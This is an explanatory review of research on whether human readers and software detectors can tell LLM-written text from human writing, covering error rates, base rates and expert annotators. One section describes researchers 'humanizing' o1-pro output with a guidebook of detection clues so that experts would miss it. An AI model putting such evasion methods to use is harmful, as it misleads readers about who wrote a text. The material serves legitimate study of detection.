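# Can readers detect AI-written text and code, and will human taste turn against machine style?

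## What it means to detect machine writing

Detecting machine writing means judging from a finished text whether a person or a computer program wrote it. The program is almost always a large language model (LLM), which learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can then write prose or code on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on LLMs. Some readers judge by eye, and others use a detector, software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text. A related question is whether people like machine writing, and whether they will still like it as they see more of it.

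Readers already encounter a lot of machine-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that an LLM had written or edited. The share was 32.8% among pages only in English, 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .gov and .edu addresses. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive and detector but put the share at 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. It found a share of more than a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages and corrected for the detector's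 errors, while Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that the detector flagged. It is unclear how much of the gap between the two estimates each difference explains.

People who need to know who wrote a text worry about different mistakes. A teacher reads an essay as evidence of what a student can do, and a false accusation can do that student serious harm. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) points out that the teacher wants to certify that a particular person wrote the essay under particular conditions, whereas a detector can only classify the wording as more or less machine-like. Publishers and prize juries also have a stake in who the author is. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it.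 The author denies using AI. Admissions readers and journal reviewers have long taken fluent prose as a sign of competence, but LLMs make it easy to produce. With fake reviews, phishing messages and propaganda from automated accounts, missing a fake does the harm, and doubting an honest message does little. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews thirty studies of whether people can spot AI-generated material. In one, consumers judged 53.2% of restaurant reviews correctly, and in another, security professionals were 57% accurate on phishing material.

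### How a language model writes

An LLM produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives an example in which, after "The study found that", a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men", 3% on "students" and less on thousands of others. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Always taking the most likely token gives dull, repetitive prose. Drawing from all the tokens without restriction lets in enough odd choices to make the text incoherent, so developers usually cut off the least likely tokens or adjust how strongly the draw favours the likely ones.

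The probabilities come from pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token across trillions of tokens from web pages, books, papers and code. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really came next slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then moves to the governor of Florida and ends with calendar facts about 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the next stage of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

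In that next stage, post-training, developers first train the base model on many requests paired with good answers. Then human raters or other models compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and adjust the LLM to make high-scoring answers more likely. They also train the LLM on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Lambert describes training on preferences as largely a matter of style.

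Training a model on raters' choices could give its writing a recognisable style, because even a slight preference among raters pushes every answer in the same direction. Juzek and Ward (2025) tried to measure such a preference in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts, and listed the words that the post-trained version used much more often. "Underscore" went from about 4 uses per million words to 125. They then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because technology companies often hire raters there, and showed them pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of the listed words they contained. Participants chose the abstract with more of those words 52.4% of the time.

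Nobody would notice such a small preference in a single rater, but training that repeatedly rewards the preferred answer could turn it into a model's habit. This amplification is conjecture, since Juzek and Ward measured only the preference. They also discarded the answers of nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks.

Comparing a model before and after post-training gives more direct evidence. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models the first 500 words of thousands of texts and asked for 500 more in the same style. The base versions of Llama 3 used most grammatical constructions at close to human rates. The post-trained versions differed much more, and OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses (such as "leaning on his agility") at 5.3 times the human rate. A simple statistical classifier distinguished post-trained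 output from human text with more than 90% accuracy, but base-model output with only about 75%.

Those models are now old. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) found that post-trained models of the following generation varied their grammar and vocabulary less than base models from 2023 did, while the prose of the *New York Times* barely changed. The two groups of models differ in age as well as in post-training, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. More recent models still have distinctive styles. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) covers six of them, including GPT 5.2, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and reports that each model's reviews formed a separate cluster when the researchers mapped them by style.

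There is some evidence against the view that post-training causes machine style. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares four base models with their post-trained versions and reports no statistically significant rise in stylistic divergence. But the average score rose in three of the four pairs, about thirteenfold in one, so the measurements look too noisy to rule out an effect. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the company. A post-trained Llama model used no em dashes in ten essays, while post-training at OpenAI had pushed the rate up to 14 per thousand words. If so, machine style is a product of particular companies' choices, and a reader who has learned to recognize one model's writing may not recognize another's.

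### Counting a judge's mistakes

The same measures apply whether the judge is a reader or a detector. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the judge correctly calls machine-written. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the judge wrongly calls machine-written. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the judge labels correctly, and the chance level is the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% when half the texts are machine-written. The base rate is the share of the judged texts that are machine-written.

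Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts are machine-written, a base rate of 10%. A judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 90 of the 100, but also flags 45 of the 900 texts that people wrote. A third of the judge's 135 accusations are therefore false. If the false positive rate were 0.5%, there would be between four and five false accusations. Accuracy largely hides this problem, because the judge with 45 false accusations still classifies 94.5% of the texts correctly. A judge who never accused anybody would classify 90% correctly.

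In general, the probability that a flagged text really is machine-written is

(base rate × true positive rate) ÷ (base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate).

In the example, the odds that a text is machine-written are 1 to 9 before any verdict. A flag multiplies those odds by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the multiplier is 18 and the odds become 2 to 1. If the false positive rate is 0.5% instead, the multiplier is 180 and the odds become 20 to 1.

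The same judge's verdicts are therefore more reliable in some places than in others. The table applies a 90% true positive rate to several base rates, including Visokay and colleagues' estimates for government and commercial web pages.

| Texts under judgement | Base rate | Share of accusations that are false, at a 5% false positive rate | The same, at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| .gov pages, August 2026 | 5.8% | 47% | 8% |
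| The worked example | 10% | 33% | 5% |
| .com pages, August 2026 | 29.5% | 12% | 1% |
| An experiment with equal halves | 50% | 5% | 0.6% |

Schnell gives a harsher example, in which one essay in a hundred is machine-written. A detector that catches 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones would then be right in only 16% of its accusations. Many experiments use equal numbers of human and machine-written texts, so a detector's accusations can be much less reliable in a classroom where few students cheat than they were in the experiment.

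Small error rates also add up over one person's work. If errors are independent, an honest applicant who submits five essays to a detector with a 0.5% false positive rate has about a 2.5% chance of at least one false flag. With a 5% false positive rate, the chance is about 23%.

To measure a false positive rate, researchers need texts that people certainly wrote, and old texts are the easiest to find. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) uses applications from before ChatGPT's release and reports very low false positive rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, when only "AI" verdicts count as detections. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" verdicts also counted and the confidence threshold was lowered. The true positive rate is much harder to establish from real applications, because nobody knows which recent applicants used an LLM.

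No judge can avoid every mistake. Schnell imagines an ideal judge who knows exactly how probable each possible text is from a human source and from a machine source. If half the texts come from each, the lowest possible error rate is half the overlap between the two distributions, so an overlap of 10% means that at least 5% of verdicts are wrong. A two-line thank-you note could plausibly come from either source. Lengthening a text never makes the ideal judge less accurate, because the longer text contains at least as much evidence. Real judges have the further difficulty that schoolchildren, lawyers and scientists writing in a second language write differently from one another, so an error rate measured on one group may not hold for another.

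### Telling apart, attributing and preferring

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether readers can tell human and machine texts apart, whether they can identify which texts are the machine's, and which they like better.

A reader could sort ten human texts and ten LLM texts into two piles without error, then label the piles the wrong way round because she takes smooth, tidy prose for the work of a careful person. Her accuracy at attribution would be 0%, even though she had told the texts apart perfectly, and one hint about which pile is which would raise it to 100%. An accuracy of 50% across a group may mean that nobody sees a difference, or that half the readers see it and label it correctly while the other half label it backwards. Telling these cases apart requires results for each reader, and Ramos notes that most of the studies he reviewed pool all the verdicts.

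In one of those studies, twenty language instructors had a 28% chance of correctly identifying machine translations from English into Arabic, well below guessing. They may have perceived a difference and reversed the labels, but instructors who called most translations human would produce the same figure without perceiving anything. Distinguishing these explanations also requires their verdicts on the human translations.

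Preference can vary independently of both of the other abilities. Ramos reports that in several studies of personal statements and research manuscripts, evaluators mistook the AI-generated documents for human work and also rated them as better. A reader may also recognize a machine text at once and still enjoy it.

Researchers use two main designs to study preference. In a blind test, they don't tell readers who or what wrote each text, so a difference in average ratings comes from the texts or from what readers guess about them. In a label test, all readers see the same text but the stated author varies. For example, half see a poem under a poet's name and half see it with a note that an AI wrote it, so any difference in ratings comes from the label. The drop in ratings when the label names an AI is the disclosure penalty. Researchers can also combine the designs, giving human and machine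 texts each a true label for some readers and a false one for others, to estimate how much of a rating depends on the words and how much on the supposed author.

Blind tests are better evidence than labeled ones of whether taste will turn against machine style, and ideally they would be repeated over years as readers see more machine prose. Readers can rate a text much lower when told that a machine wrote it, even if they would have admired it without the label.

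Blind tests also vary in how much readers know beforehand. In one conversation study in Ramos's review, participants who knew that their partner might be a chatbot judged correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned. The study had only 21 participants, so these figures are rough. Still, most detection experiments ask readers to look for a machine, and hardly anyone reads a restaurant review or a newspaper that way.

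## Readers who did no better than chance: the online profile experiments

Researchers still cite a finding that people correctly judge whether a machine wrote a text 50 to 52% of the time. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicious customer reviews on Amazon, cited it in the present tense in September 2026. The finding comes from experiments on language models older than ChatGPT. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked about 4,600 people to judge short self-descriptions from lodging, dating and freelance-work sites. A journal published the paper in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared.

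The researchers fine-tuned language models on real profiles, which means they trained finished models further on a small, chosen set of texts. For lodging, they fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on 28,890 Airbnb host profiles. For dating and freelance work, they fine-tuned a version of the newer GPT-3 on profiles from OkCupid and Guru.com. Each participant in the three main experiments read 12 or 16 profiles of 30 to 90 words, half of them machine-written, and rated each one on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". Jakesch and colleagues counted "not sure" as suspecting that a machine wrote the profile, but they got similar results using the whole scale.

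Participants judged 52.2% of the lodging profiles correctly. In the dating experiment, half the participants could earn a $3 bonus on top of their $1.40 fee by judging at least 9 of 12 profiles correctly, and they were right 51.6% of the time. In the freelance experiment, half learned after each answer whether it was correct, and their accuracy was 51.2%. Neither the bonus nor the feedback made a difference. Neither people who took longer nor those with more technical knowledge did better. Participants over 50 were right 53% of the time, compared with 51% for younger participants.

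### Cues that pointed the wrong way

Participants agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce, so they must have shared some habits of judgment. Since they were right only about half the time, some of those habits must have been bad. When they explained their judgments, they mentioned content most often (40% of explanations), then grammar (28%) and tone (24%). They took details about family and life experience as signs of a human writer. Some attributed grammatical mistakes to a clumsy program, while others saw them as human error.

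Because people often misreport their own reasoning, Jakesch and colleagues also analyzed the profiles themselves. They had 1,300 other people mark profiles as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, and used software to count features such as long words and pronouns. They then fitted one statistical model to predict whether readers suspected a machine and another to predict whether a machine had written the profile. The table shows how the odds of each outcome changed as each feature increased.

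| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers suspected a machine | Odds that a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical mistakes | +5% | −15% |
| Unusual word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | no clear difference |
| Family words | −9% | no clear difference |

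Readers correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of machine writing but gave them too little weight, and most of their other cues were useless or pointed the wrong way. A simple rule that called a profile machine-written if at least a third of the people marking it had found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. The profiles therefore contained some usable evidence, though perhaps not much, since 58.8% is still a poor score. The experiments don't establish how well an ideal reader could have done with sixty words.

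Readers' shared bad habits also make their judgments predictable. In three further experiments, Jakesch and colleagues generated a large number of new profiles, used software trained on the earlier participants' verdicts to score how human each would seem, and kept a sample from the top fifth. New participants took 65.7% of these for human, compared with 51.6% of ordinary machine-written profiles and 51.7% of real ones. On the freelance site the figure was 71%. One of the selected freelancer profiles describes a mother of three and grandmother of two in Iowa who loves to tell stories and make people laugh. The increase came from selecting profiles that matched what readers expected of a person, not from any improvement in the models' writing.

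### Newer models, slightly better readers

These were base models, as defined in the previous section. They had been fine-tuned to imitate profiles but had not been through post-training, so the experiment left out something that might make today's machine prose recognizable. On the other hand, newer models make fewer of the blunders that readers could once catch. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, a comparison of seven models writing in Japanese, cites an earlier experiment in which accuracy fell from 58% on GPT-2's texts to 50% on GPT-3's.

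A study of news items appears to confirm the earlier result for later models. It used JudgeGPT, a website where volunteers read short items and rate them on two sliders, one from "machine" to "human" and the other from "fake" to "legitimate". In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on items by six models released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B. Human and machine items got nearly the same average on the first slider, and every model's average fell between 0.44 and 0.55, close to the middle. The researchers conclude that people cannot tell human and machine items apart.

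The data are too thin for that. About 98% of the items were machine-written, so if people saw them in proportion, fewer than fifty judgments concerned human writing. An average rating in the middle of the slider also doesn't mean 50% accuracy, because half the readers could have been sure a machine wrote the text and the other half sure a person did. Loth and colleagues did find two groups, "skeptics" who distrusted everything and "believers" who trusted most of it. Readers who said they knew a lot about fake news were more accurate, but when nearly every item is machine-written, a suspicious reader scores well without any skill. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, because if everyone judged at least five items, there would be more than 5,000 judgments, which exceeds the reported total.

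The ranking of the models also changed between reports. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), an earlier analysis from the same website, covered 918 judgments by 154 people, and GPT-4's items seemed far more human than any other model's. In the later report, that gap had disappeared.

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues ran a more balanced test in *TURING*, presented at the language-resources conference LREC in May 2026. They used 500 texts in ten genres, half by people and half by LLMs, and analyzed 7,943 judgments from 214 participants. Readers were right around 59% of the time and leaned slightly towards answering "human". They did better on structured and factual genres than on complex ones, and better on some models than on others, but they barely improved with practice. Two detectors reached 88% on the same texts. Even so, if only one text in ten were machine-written and the detectors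 erred equally often on human and machine texts, people would have written more than half of the texts flagged as AI.

The review by Ramos, which covers images and voices as well as text, is more pessimistic than its numbers require. The researchers doubted that people beat chance in 17 of the thirty studies, all from 2025 and 2026, and concluded that people do in six. The other seven studies took no position. Ramos counts only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text as clearly above 50%. One comes from the conversation study in which participants knew that they might be talking to a chatbot. The other is for stories in Hungarian, where 576 readers were right 66% of the time.

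That count depends on Ramos's margins of error, which he based on the number of readers, ignoring how many texts each had judged. In one study, two raters of applications to a physical therapy course identified machine-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample of two, the margin of error extends down to about 33%, so he counted this result as compatible with guessing. Ramos also searched only one database and screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 results. His average for application statements and academic writing combined is 58%, almost the same as in *TURING*. So the Jakesch result has roughly held up. Ordinary readers are still poor judges, though with recent models their average accuracy is more often in the high fifties than at 50%.

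### How readers explain a verdict

In *It's Giving AI*, Velasquez and Teston (2026) were more interested in readers' reasons for their judgments than in their accuracy. They gave research abstracts to 76 people, nearly all teachers, staff and students in higher education. The human abstracts came from a journal of undergraduate research and predated widespread use of generative AI. ChatGPT or Google's Gemini had rewritten others. Sixty-one people read one abstract of each kind online, and 40 labeled both correctly. The other 15 met in six focus groups, and each group had three abstracts: one by a student, one by a chatbot and one by both.

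Only one of the six groups labeled all three abstracts correctly, but no group confused the purely human abstract with the purely machine-written one. All their mistakes involved the mixed text. A group assigning the three labels at random would avoid that confusion half the time, so six such groups would all avoid it about once in 64 attempts. Discussion did not always help, since three of the four people who had all three right at first gave way to the rest of their group.

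Most readers started with a hunch, which Velasquez and Teston call "felt sense", and then looked for evidence. A particular word or construction prompted the hunch. The most common triggers were grammar and sentence structure, followed by whether the abstract followed genre conventions and whether it seemed to have a personality. Everyone who mentioned an opening rhetorical question thought it was a sign of human writing. Genre conventions didn't help, because some readers took conformity as a sign of AI and others as a sign of a student writer. One focus group participant asked whether a phrase was "odd in a human way or odd in an AI way".

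Grammatical mistakes became a more useful cue after the profile experiments. Jakesch's participants were slightly more suspicious of profiles with mistakes, although people had written most of those profiles. By 2025, Velasquez and Teston's readers generally took mistakes as a sign of a student and flawless grammar as a sign of a chatbot. Most of these readers taught writing, so it is unclear whether the public has learned the same thing.

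Some readers lost confidence when they had to explain their reasons. One wrote that the more they explained their choice, the more likely the opposite seemed. Others were embarrassed to realize they were treating errors as a sign of student writing. Velasquez and Teston suggest that instructors practise making these judgments together, in a setting where nobody is accused.

### What an average near 50% leaves open

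The profile experiments were too short to identify a reader who is unusually good at spotting AI-written text. Someone guessing on 12 profiles has a 7% chance of getting at least 9 right, while someone who can spot them 70% of the time would reach that score only about half the time. A high scorer could therefore be lucky or skilled, and the group average includes both kinds of reader.

Studies that examined individual differences have found that some readers detect AI-written text better than others. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) report that people did better than chance overall and differed widely in accuracy, and that a measure of abstract reasoning predicted these differences well. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), a study of an online game that used models of GPT-2's generation, players also varied widely in skill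 and improved over time.

Opposite judgments can also cancel out in an average. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, gave 68 translators in Milan three short stories in Italian, two by ChatGPT and one that Alberto Moravia published in 1954. They scored each from 0 (human) to 10 (machine). The averages were 4.8 for Moravia and 4.2 and 5.6 for ChatGPT, which looks like guessing. But 11 translators separated the stories clearly and correctly, and 9 separated them just as clearly but got them backwards.

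Farrell calculates a 2.5% probability that eleven or more would succeed by luck. The probability rises to about 13% if the translators assumed that at least one story was human, so the evidence of skill is only suggestive. The translators who succeeded tended to notice sentences of uniform length and contradictions in the plot. Correct grammar and emotional tone misled people, as similar cues had misled the readers of profiles. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* quotes 46.6% accuracy for poems, where readers may also have noticed a difference and misinterpreted it.

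It is less clear whether practice would help ordinary readers. The feedback in the freelance experiment had no effect, but the training lasted only about three minutes, with 12 profiles at a median of 14 seconds each. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, and chose which was which. Those who received immediate feedback became more accurate than those who did not. Without feedback, people were least accurate when they felt most confident. Part of the gain may come from the paired design, since comparing two texts is easier than judging one, and from GPT-4o's more distinctive style. With GPT-3, training had raised accuracy only to about 55%.

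Some people do far better than any of these averages. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) set out to measure the best people can do, and its 19 annotators averaged 87.6% across nine languages. Five frequent chatbot users in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) did better still. These results contradict the claim that people cannot tell AI text from human text, but they are compatible with the 59% in *TURING* if the skill is real and uncommon. The 2022 estimate still seems about right for an unpracticed reader who is skimming a dating profile and has no particular reason to be suspicious.

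## Five frequent chatbot users who together misjudged one article in 300

Some experienced readers do far better than the people who judged dating profiles. The strongest evidence is an experiment that Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer published in July 2025 as *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They collected 150 short non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times*, *Scientific American* and the Associated Press. An LLM wrote a counterpart to each article from its title, subtitle, publication and approximate length. The human and machine articles both averaged just over 700 words.

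Freelancers hired on Upwork read the articles in rounds of 60, half written by people and half by an LLM. They did not see the titles or know that the articles came in pairs. For each article, they gave a verdict, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that influenced them and explained their decision in a paragraph. This took at least five minutes per article, and nobody told them whether they were right.

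### How the researchers found the five

Russell and colleagues first had five freelancers judge 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four of the freelancers either did not use LLMs or used them only for tasks other than writing. On average, these four identified 56.7% of the AI-written articles and mistook 51.7% of the human-written ones for AI-written (52.5% elsewhere in the paper). They were right about 52% of the time, like the readers of profiles, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The fifth freelancer, who edited LLM output every day, misjudged two of the 60 articles.

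To find more people like the fifth, the researchers recruited ten editors and writers who often used LLMs and gave them five articles that most of the original group had misjudged. The five who got at least four right went on to judge the rest of the 60 articles, and four of them reached the required 90%. These four and the original top scorer are the paper's "experts". In the first round they identified 92.7% of the machine-written articles and mistook 4.0% of the human ones for machine-written, or 3.3% if one averages their individual scores.

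The first-round figures overstate the experts' accuracy, because nobody who scored below 90% in that round could become an expert. Later rounds, with new articles, are a fairer test. Frequent chatbot use was not enough to make someone an expert. Six of the ten experienced recruits did not qualify, although some of those who failed on the five hard articles might have done well on the full set. One of the four non-experts also used chatbots every day, but worked in finance and operations.

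### Five rounds

The second round used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which only one of the five experts had used before. In the third, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. The fourth used o1-pro, an OpenAI model released during the study that reasons at length before it answers.

For the fifth round, the researchers tried to humanize the articles, or make machine text look human-written. They paid each expert $45 to list the clues they looked for, and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They gave o1-pro the guidebook and sample articles, and told it to write an article that a reader with the guidebook could not identify as AI-written.

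The table gives the five experts' average score in each round, the score of the expert the paper calls Annotator 3, and the result of a majority vote, meaning the verdict of at least three experts.

| Machine-written articles by | Caught by the average expert | Human articles the average expert wrongly accused | Caught by Annotator 3 | Caught by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% | 100% |
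| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 93.3% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 16.7% | 96.7% |
| o1-pro, humanized | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 100% |

The majority of the five never labeled a human-written article as AI-written. Its only mistake in 300 articles was taking one by o1-pro for human writing. Of the automatic detectors tested on the same articles, only Pangram, a commercial one, did about as well.

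### What the experts noticed

The non-experts took any elaborate word as a sign of AI and expected people to write more grammatically than chatbots. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, so they mistook many journalists' articles for machine writing. The experts knew which words chatbots overused at the time, such as "crucial" and "testament", and knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than chatbots do.

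The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar and originality in about a quarter each. They also noticed subtler signs, such as that everyone quoted in a machine-written article tended to talk in the same voice, and that journalists keep writing "says" where a model varies it with "notes" and "explains". Paraphrasing did not hide the vocabulary. Among correct explanations, the share that mentioned typical AI words rose from 70% for ordinary GPT-4o articles to 88% for paraphrased ones, probably because GPT-4o did the paraphrasing and reintroduced the words it tends to overuse.

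Clues that work on one model can fail on another. Annotator 2 relied heavily on overused words and had never used Claude. In the Claude round, this expert caught only 80% of the machine-written articles and mislabeled 30% of the human-written ones as AI.

Annotator 3 caught 28 of 30 paraphrased articles but only 5 of 30 by o1-pro, and then none of the humanized ones, calling almost every article human. This expert gave more weight to signs of human writing than to signs of machine writing, and took o1-pro's contractions, slang and casual words such as "just" and "actually" as evidence of a human author. None of Annotator 3's explanations mentioned formality in the second and third rounds, but two thirds did in the fourth and 83% in the fifth. Annotator 3 received no feedback that would have revealed the mistakes.

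Annotator 1 reacted to the humanized round in the opposite way, still catching 90% of the machine-written articles but wrongly labeling 7 of the 30 human-written ones as AI, up from 2 of 30 in the previous round.

### Why five votes beat one

Over all five rounds, the average expert caught 87% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 6% of the human-written ones. The five experts' 1,500 verdicts included 98 misses and 42 false alarms. Only one article got three wrong votes, a majority.

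A majority of five is wrong only when at least three of its members are wrong about the same article. If each member errs with probability q, and their errors are independent, this happens with probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

If five independent readers are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 0.9% of the time. Voting does little for people who are nearly guessing. Five readers with the 52.2% accuracy that Jakesch and colleagues measured on lodging profiles would reach only about 54% by majority vote.

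The five experts' combined results are close to what independent errors would produce, although independence is a strong assumption. Given each expert's error rates in each round, independent errors would lead the group to miss 1.2 machine-written articles and make 0.1 false accusations on average. The group actually missed one and made no false accusations.

This is probably because the experts looked for different things. Annotator 1 was the only one to notice names, and about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included somebody called Emily or Sarah. Annotators 2 and 3 watched for grammar and for lists of exactly three examples. Annotator 4 focused on flow and how specific the details were, and Annotator 5 on whether quotations sounded natural.

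The one article the majority got wrong, about the search for a ninth planet, supports this explanation. The three experts who paid most attention to vocabulary and sentence structure all misjudged it because they found too little evidence of either kind. Yet the article quotes an astronomer as saying "This isn't just another telescope" before saying what it is instead, a construction that one of the experts had flagged as typical of AI. Readers who share a bad rule would make the same mistake much more often, and a vote among them would only make them more confident.

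The majority mislabeled none of the 150 human articles, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as 2%, since a judge with that rate would make no mistakes on 150 articles about one time in twenty. If 10% of articles were AI-written, a 2% rate would make about 15% of the majority's accusations false, compared with more than a third for a single expert with the group's average error rates. Five verdicts cost about $14 per article and the experts had a week for each round, so few schools or publishers could check everything this way.

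The experiment shows that such readers exist, but five people whom the researchers selected to resemble one top scorer cannot show how common they are. The human-written articles were all professionally edited American non-fiction, and the machine versions had no human revision, which is not how many people use chatbots. Newer models have since replaced all three in the experiment, and Annotator 3's failure suggests that a reader's clues can quickly stop working when the model changes.

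### Expert readers in other languages

Wang and colleagues tested expert readers on a much wider range of texts, from 16 datasets that included Chinese question-and-answer posts, Italian crime news and Kazakh encyclopedia articles. The 19 annotators were students and researchers in language technology, all with experience of LLM text, and they judged nearly 9,000 examples in their native languages.

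Accuracy averaged 87.6% but ranged from 50.1% to 100%. One annotator identified every item of Russian news correctly, and five who judged Chinese answers averaged 99.6%. But one annotator who judged Arabic tweets and another who judged Vietnamese Wikipedia articles did no better than chance. Tweets contain few words to judge, and Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because so much of it is in their training data.

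Most of these tests were also easier than judging one text at a time, because the annotators usually saw a human text and a machine text side by side and chose the human one. To estimate how much this helps, suppose that each text gives the reader an impression of how machine-like it is, that these impressions vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, and that machine texts seem more machine-like by d on average. A reader who sees one text does best by calling it machine-written when the impression is above the midpoint between the two averages, and is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A reader who sees one of each only has to compare the two impressions. Their difference has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so the reader is right with probability Φ(d/√2).

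Under this model, 87.6% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 79% on single texts. Accuracy was 50.1% on the Arabic tweets and 80% on the Russian academic summaries, the two datasets that Wang and colleagues presented one text at a time. Their 87.6% is therefore not directly comparable with the scores of Russell's experts, who judged each article separately.

Wang and colleagues also asked their annotators to write better prompts, which told the models to include specific details, avoid formulaic structure and vary the length and mood of their texts. The same annotators' accuracy dropped to 72.5% on the new texts. Russell's experts seem to have handled humanized text better, but this is partly because the paper emphasizes their majority vote. The individual experts' average accuracy fell from about 95% in the first round to 83% in the last, and Annotator 3 accounted for about three quarters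 of the drop.

### Tests on newer models

In October 2026, after reading some instructions, a reader with no special experience of chatbots did about as well as an average expert. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026) studied the introductions of 76 applied linguistics papers. Four models wrote new introductions to the same papers, using the rest of each paper and the works cited in the original introduction. The study then compared the order of the arguments.

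They used a standard scheme from the study of academic writing, in which an introduction establishes a field of research, points out a gap in it and presents the new study as filling the gap. People often depart from this order, and 28% of the human introductions left out one of the three parts. The models nearly always included all three. None of their 608 introductions opened with the new study, though some human introductions do.

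A student researcher from outside the project read a guide to the scheme and a summary of these tendencies, then judged 120 introductions one at a time. Half were originals and half were by Claude Opus 4.8, a model from 2026. The student was right about 108, with six mistakes in each direction. The student cited the argument's structure as a reason for 118 of the judgments and the writing style for only 15. Half of Claude's introductions came from a prompt that explained the scheme and said the parts could appear in any order. The student identified all 30 of these, compared with 24 of the 30 written without the explanation. The explanation had made Claude follow the textbook order more rigidly.

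This result comes from one reader in one field, and it is unclear how well the same summary would work on essays or news. The error rates are also too high to justify accusing anyone. If one introduction in ten were machine-written, half of this reader's accusations would be false.

Ordinary readers still do poorly at detecting text from recent models. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers recognized as AI 43.0% of the posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemma 3, a small Google model, and recognized 67.3% of the human posts as human. The paper concludes that readers do not notice the alteration, but they showed some ability to tell the posts apart, because they called only about 22% of the human posts AI. They recognized Claude's posts more often than Gemma's (48.9% against 37.2%). Telling Claude not to sound like AI did not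 help, as readers recognized 52.6% of the posts it altered under that instruction.

These models already have successors, whose prose still has a recognizable signature, at least to other models. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), three of the latest models from Anthropic and Google each identified the lab behind a text at least 97.6% of the time. That result does not show that a person could do the same.

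### Learning from feedback

Russell's experts had no training, and the researchers suggest feedback would improve them. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, by Milička, Marklová and colleagues, tested whether feedback helps ordinary readers. GPT-4o continued several hundred Czech texts from many genres, and the researchers cut passages of about 100 words from the machine continuations and from the real ones. Each participant compared 17 pairs of passages. Those told after each pair whether they were right averaged 65.1%, and the rest averaged 55.4%. By the model above, these scores correspond to about 61% and 54% on single texts.

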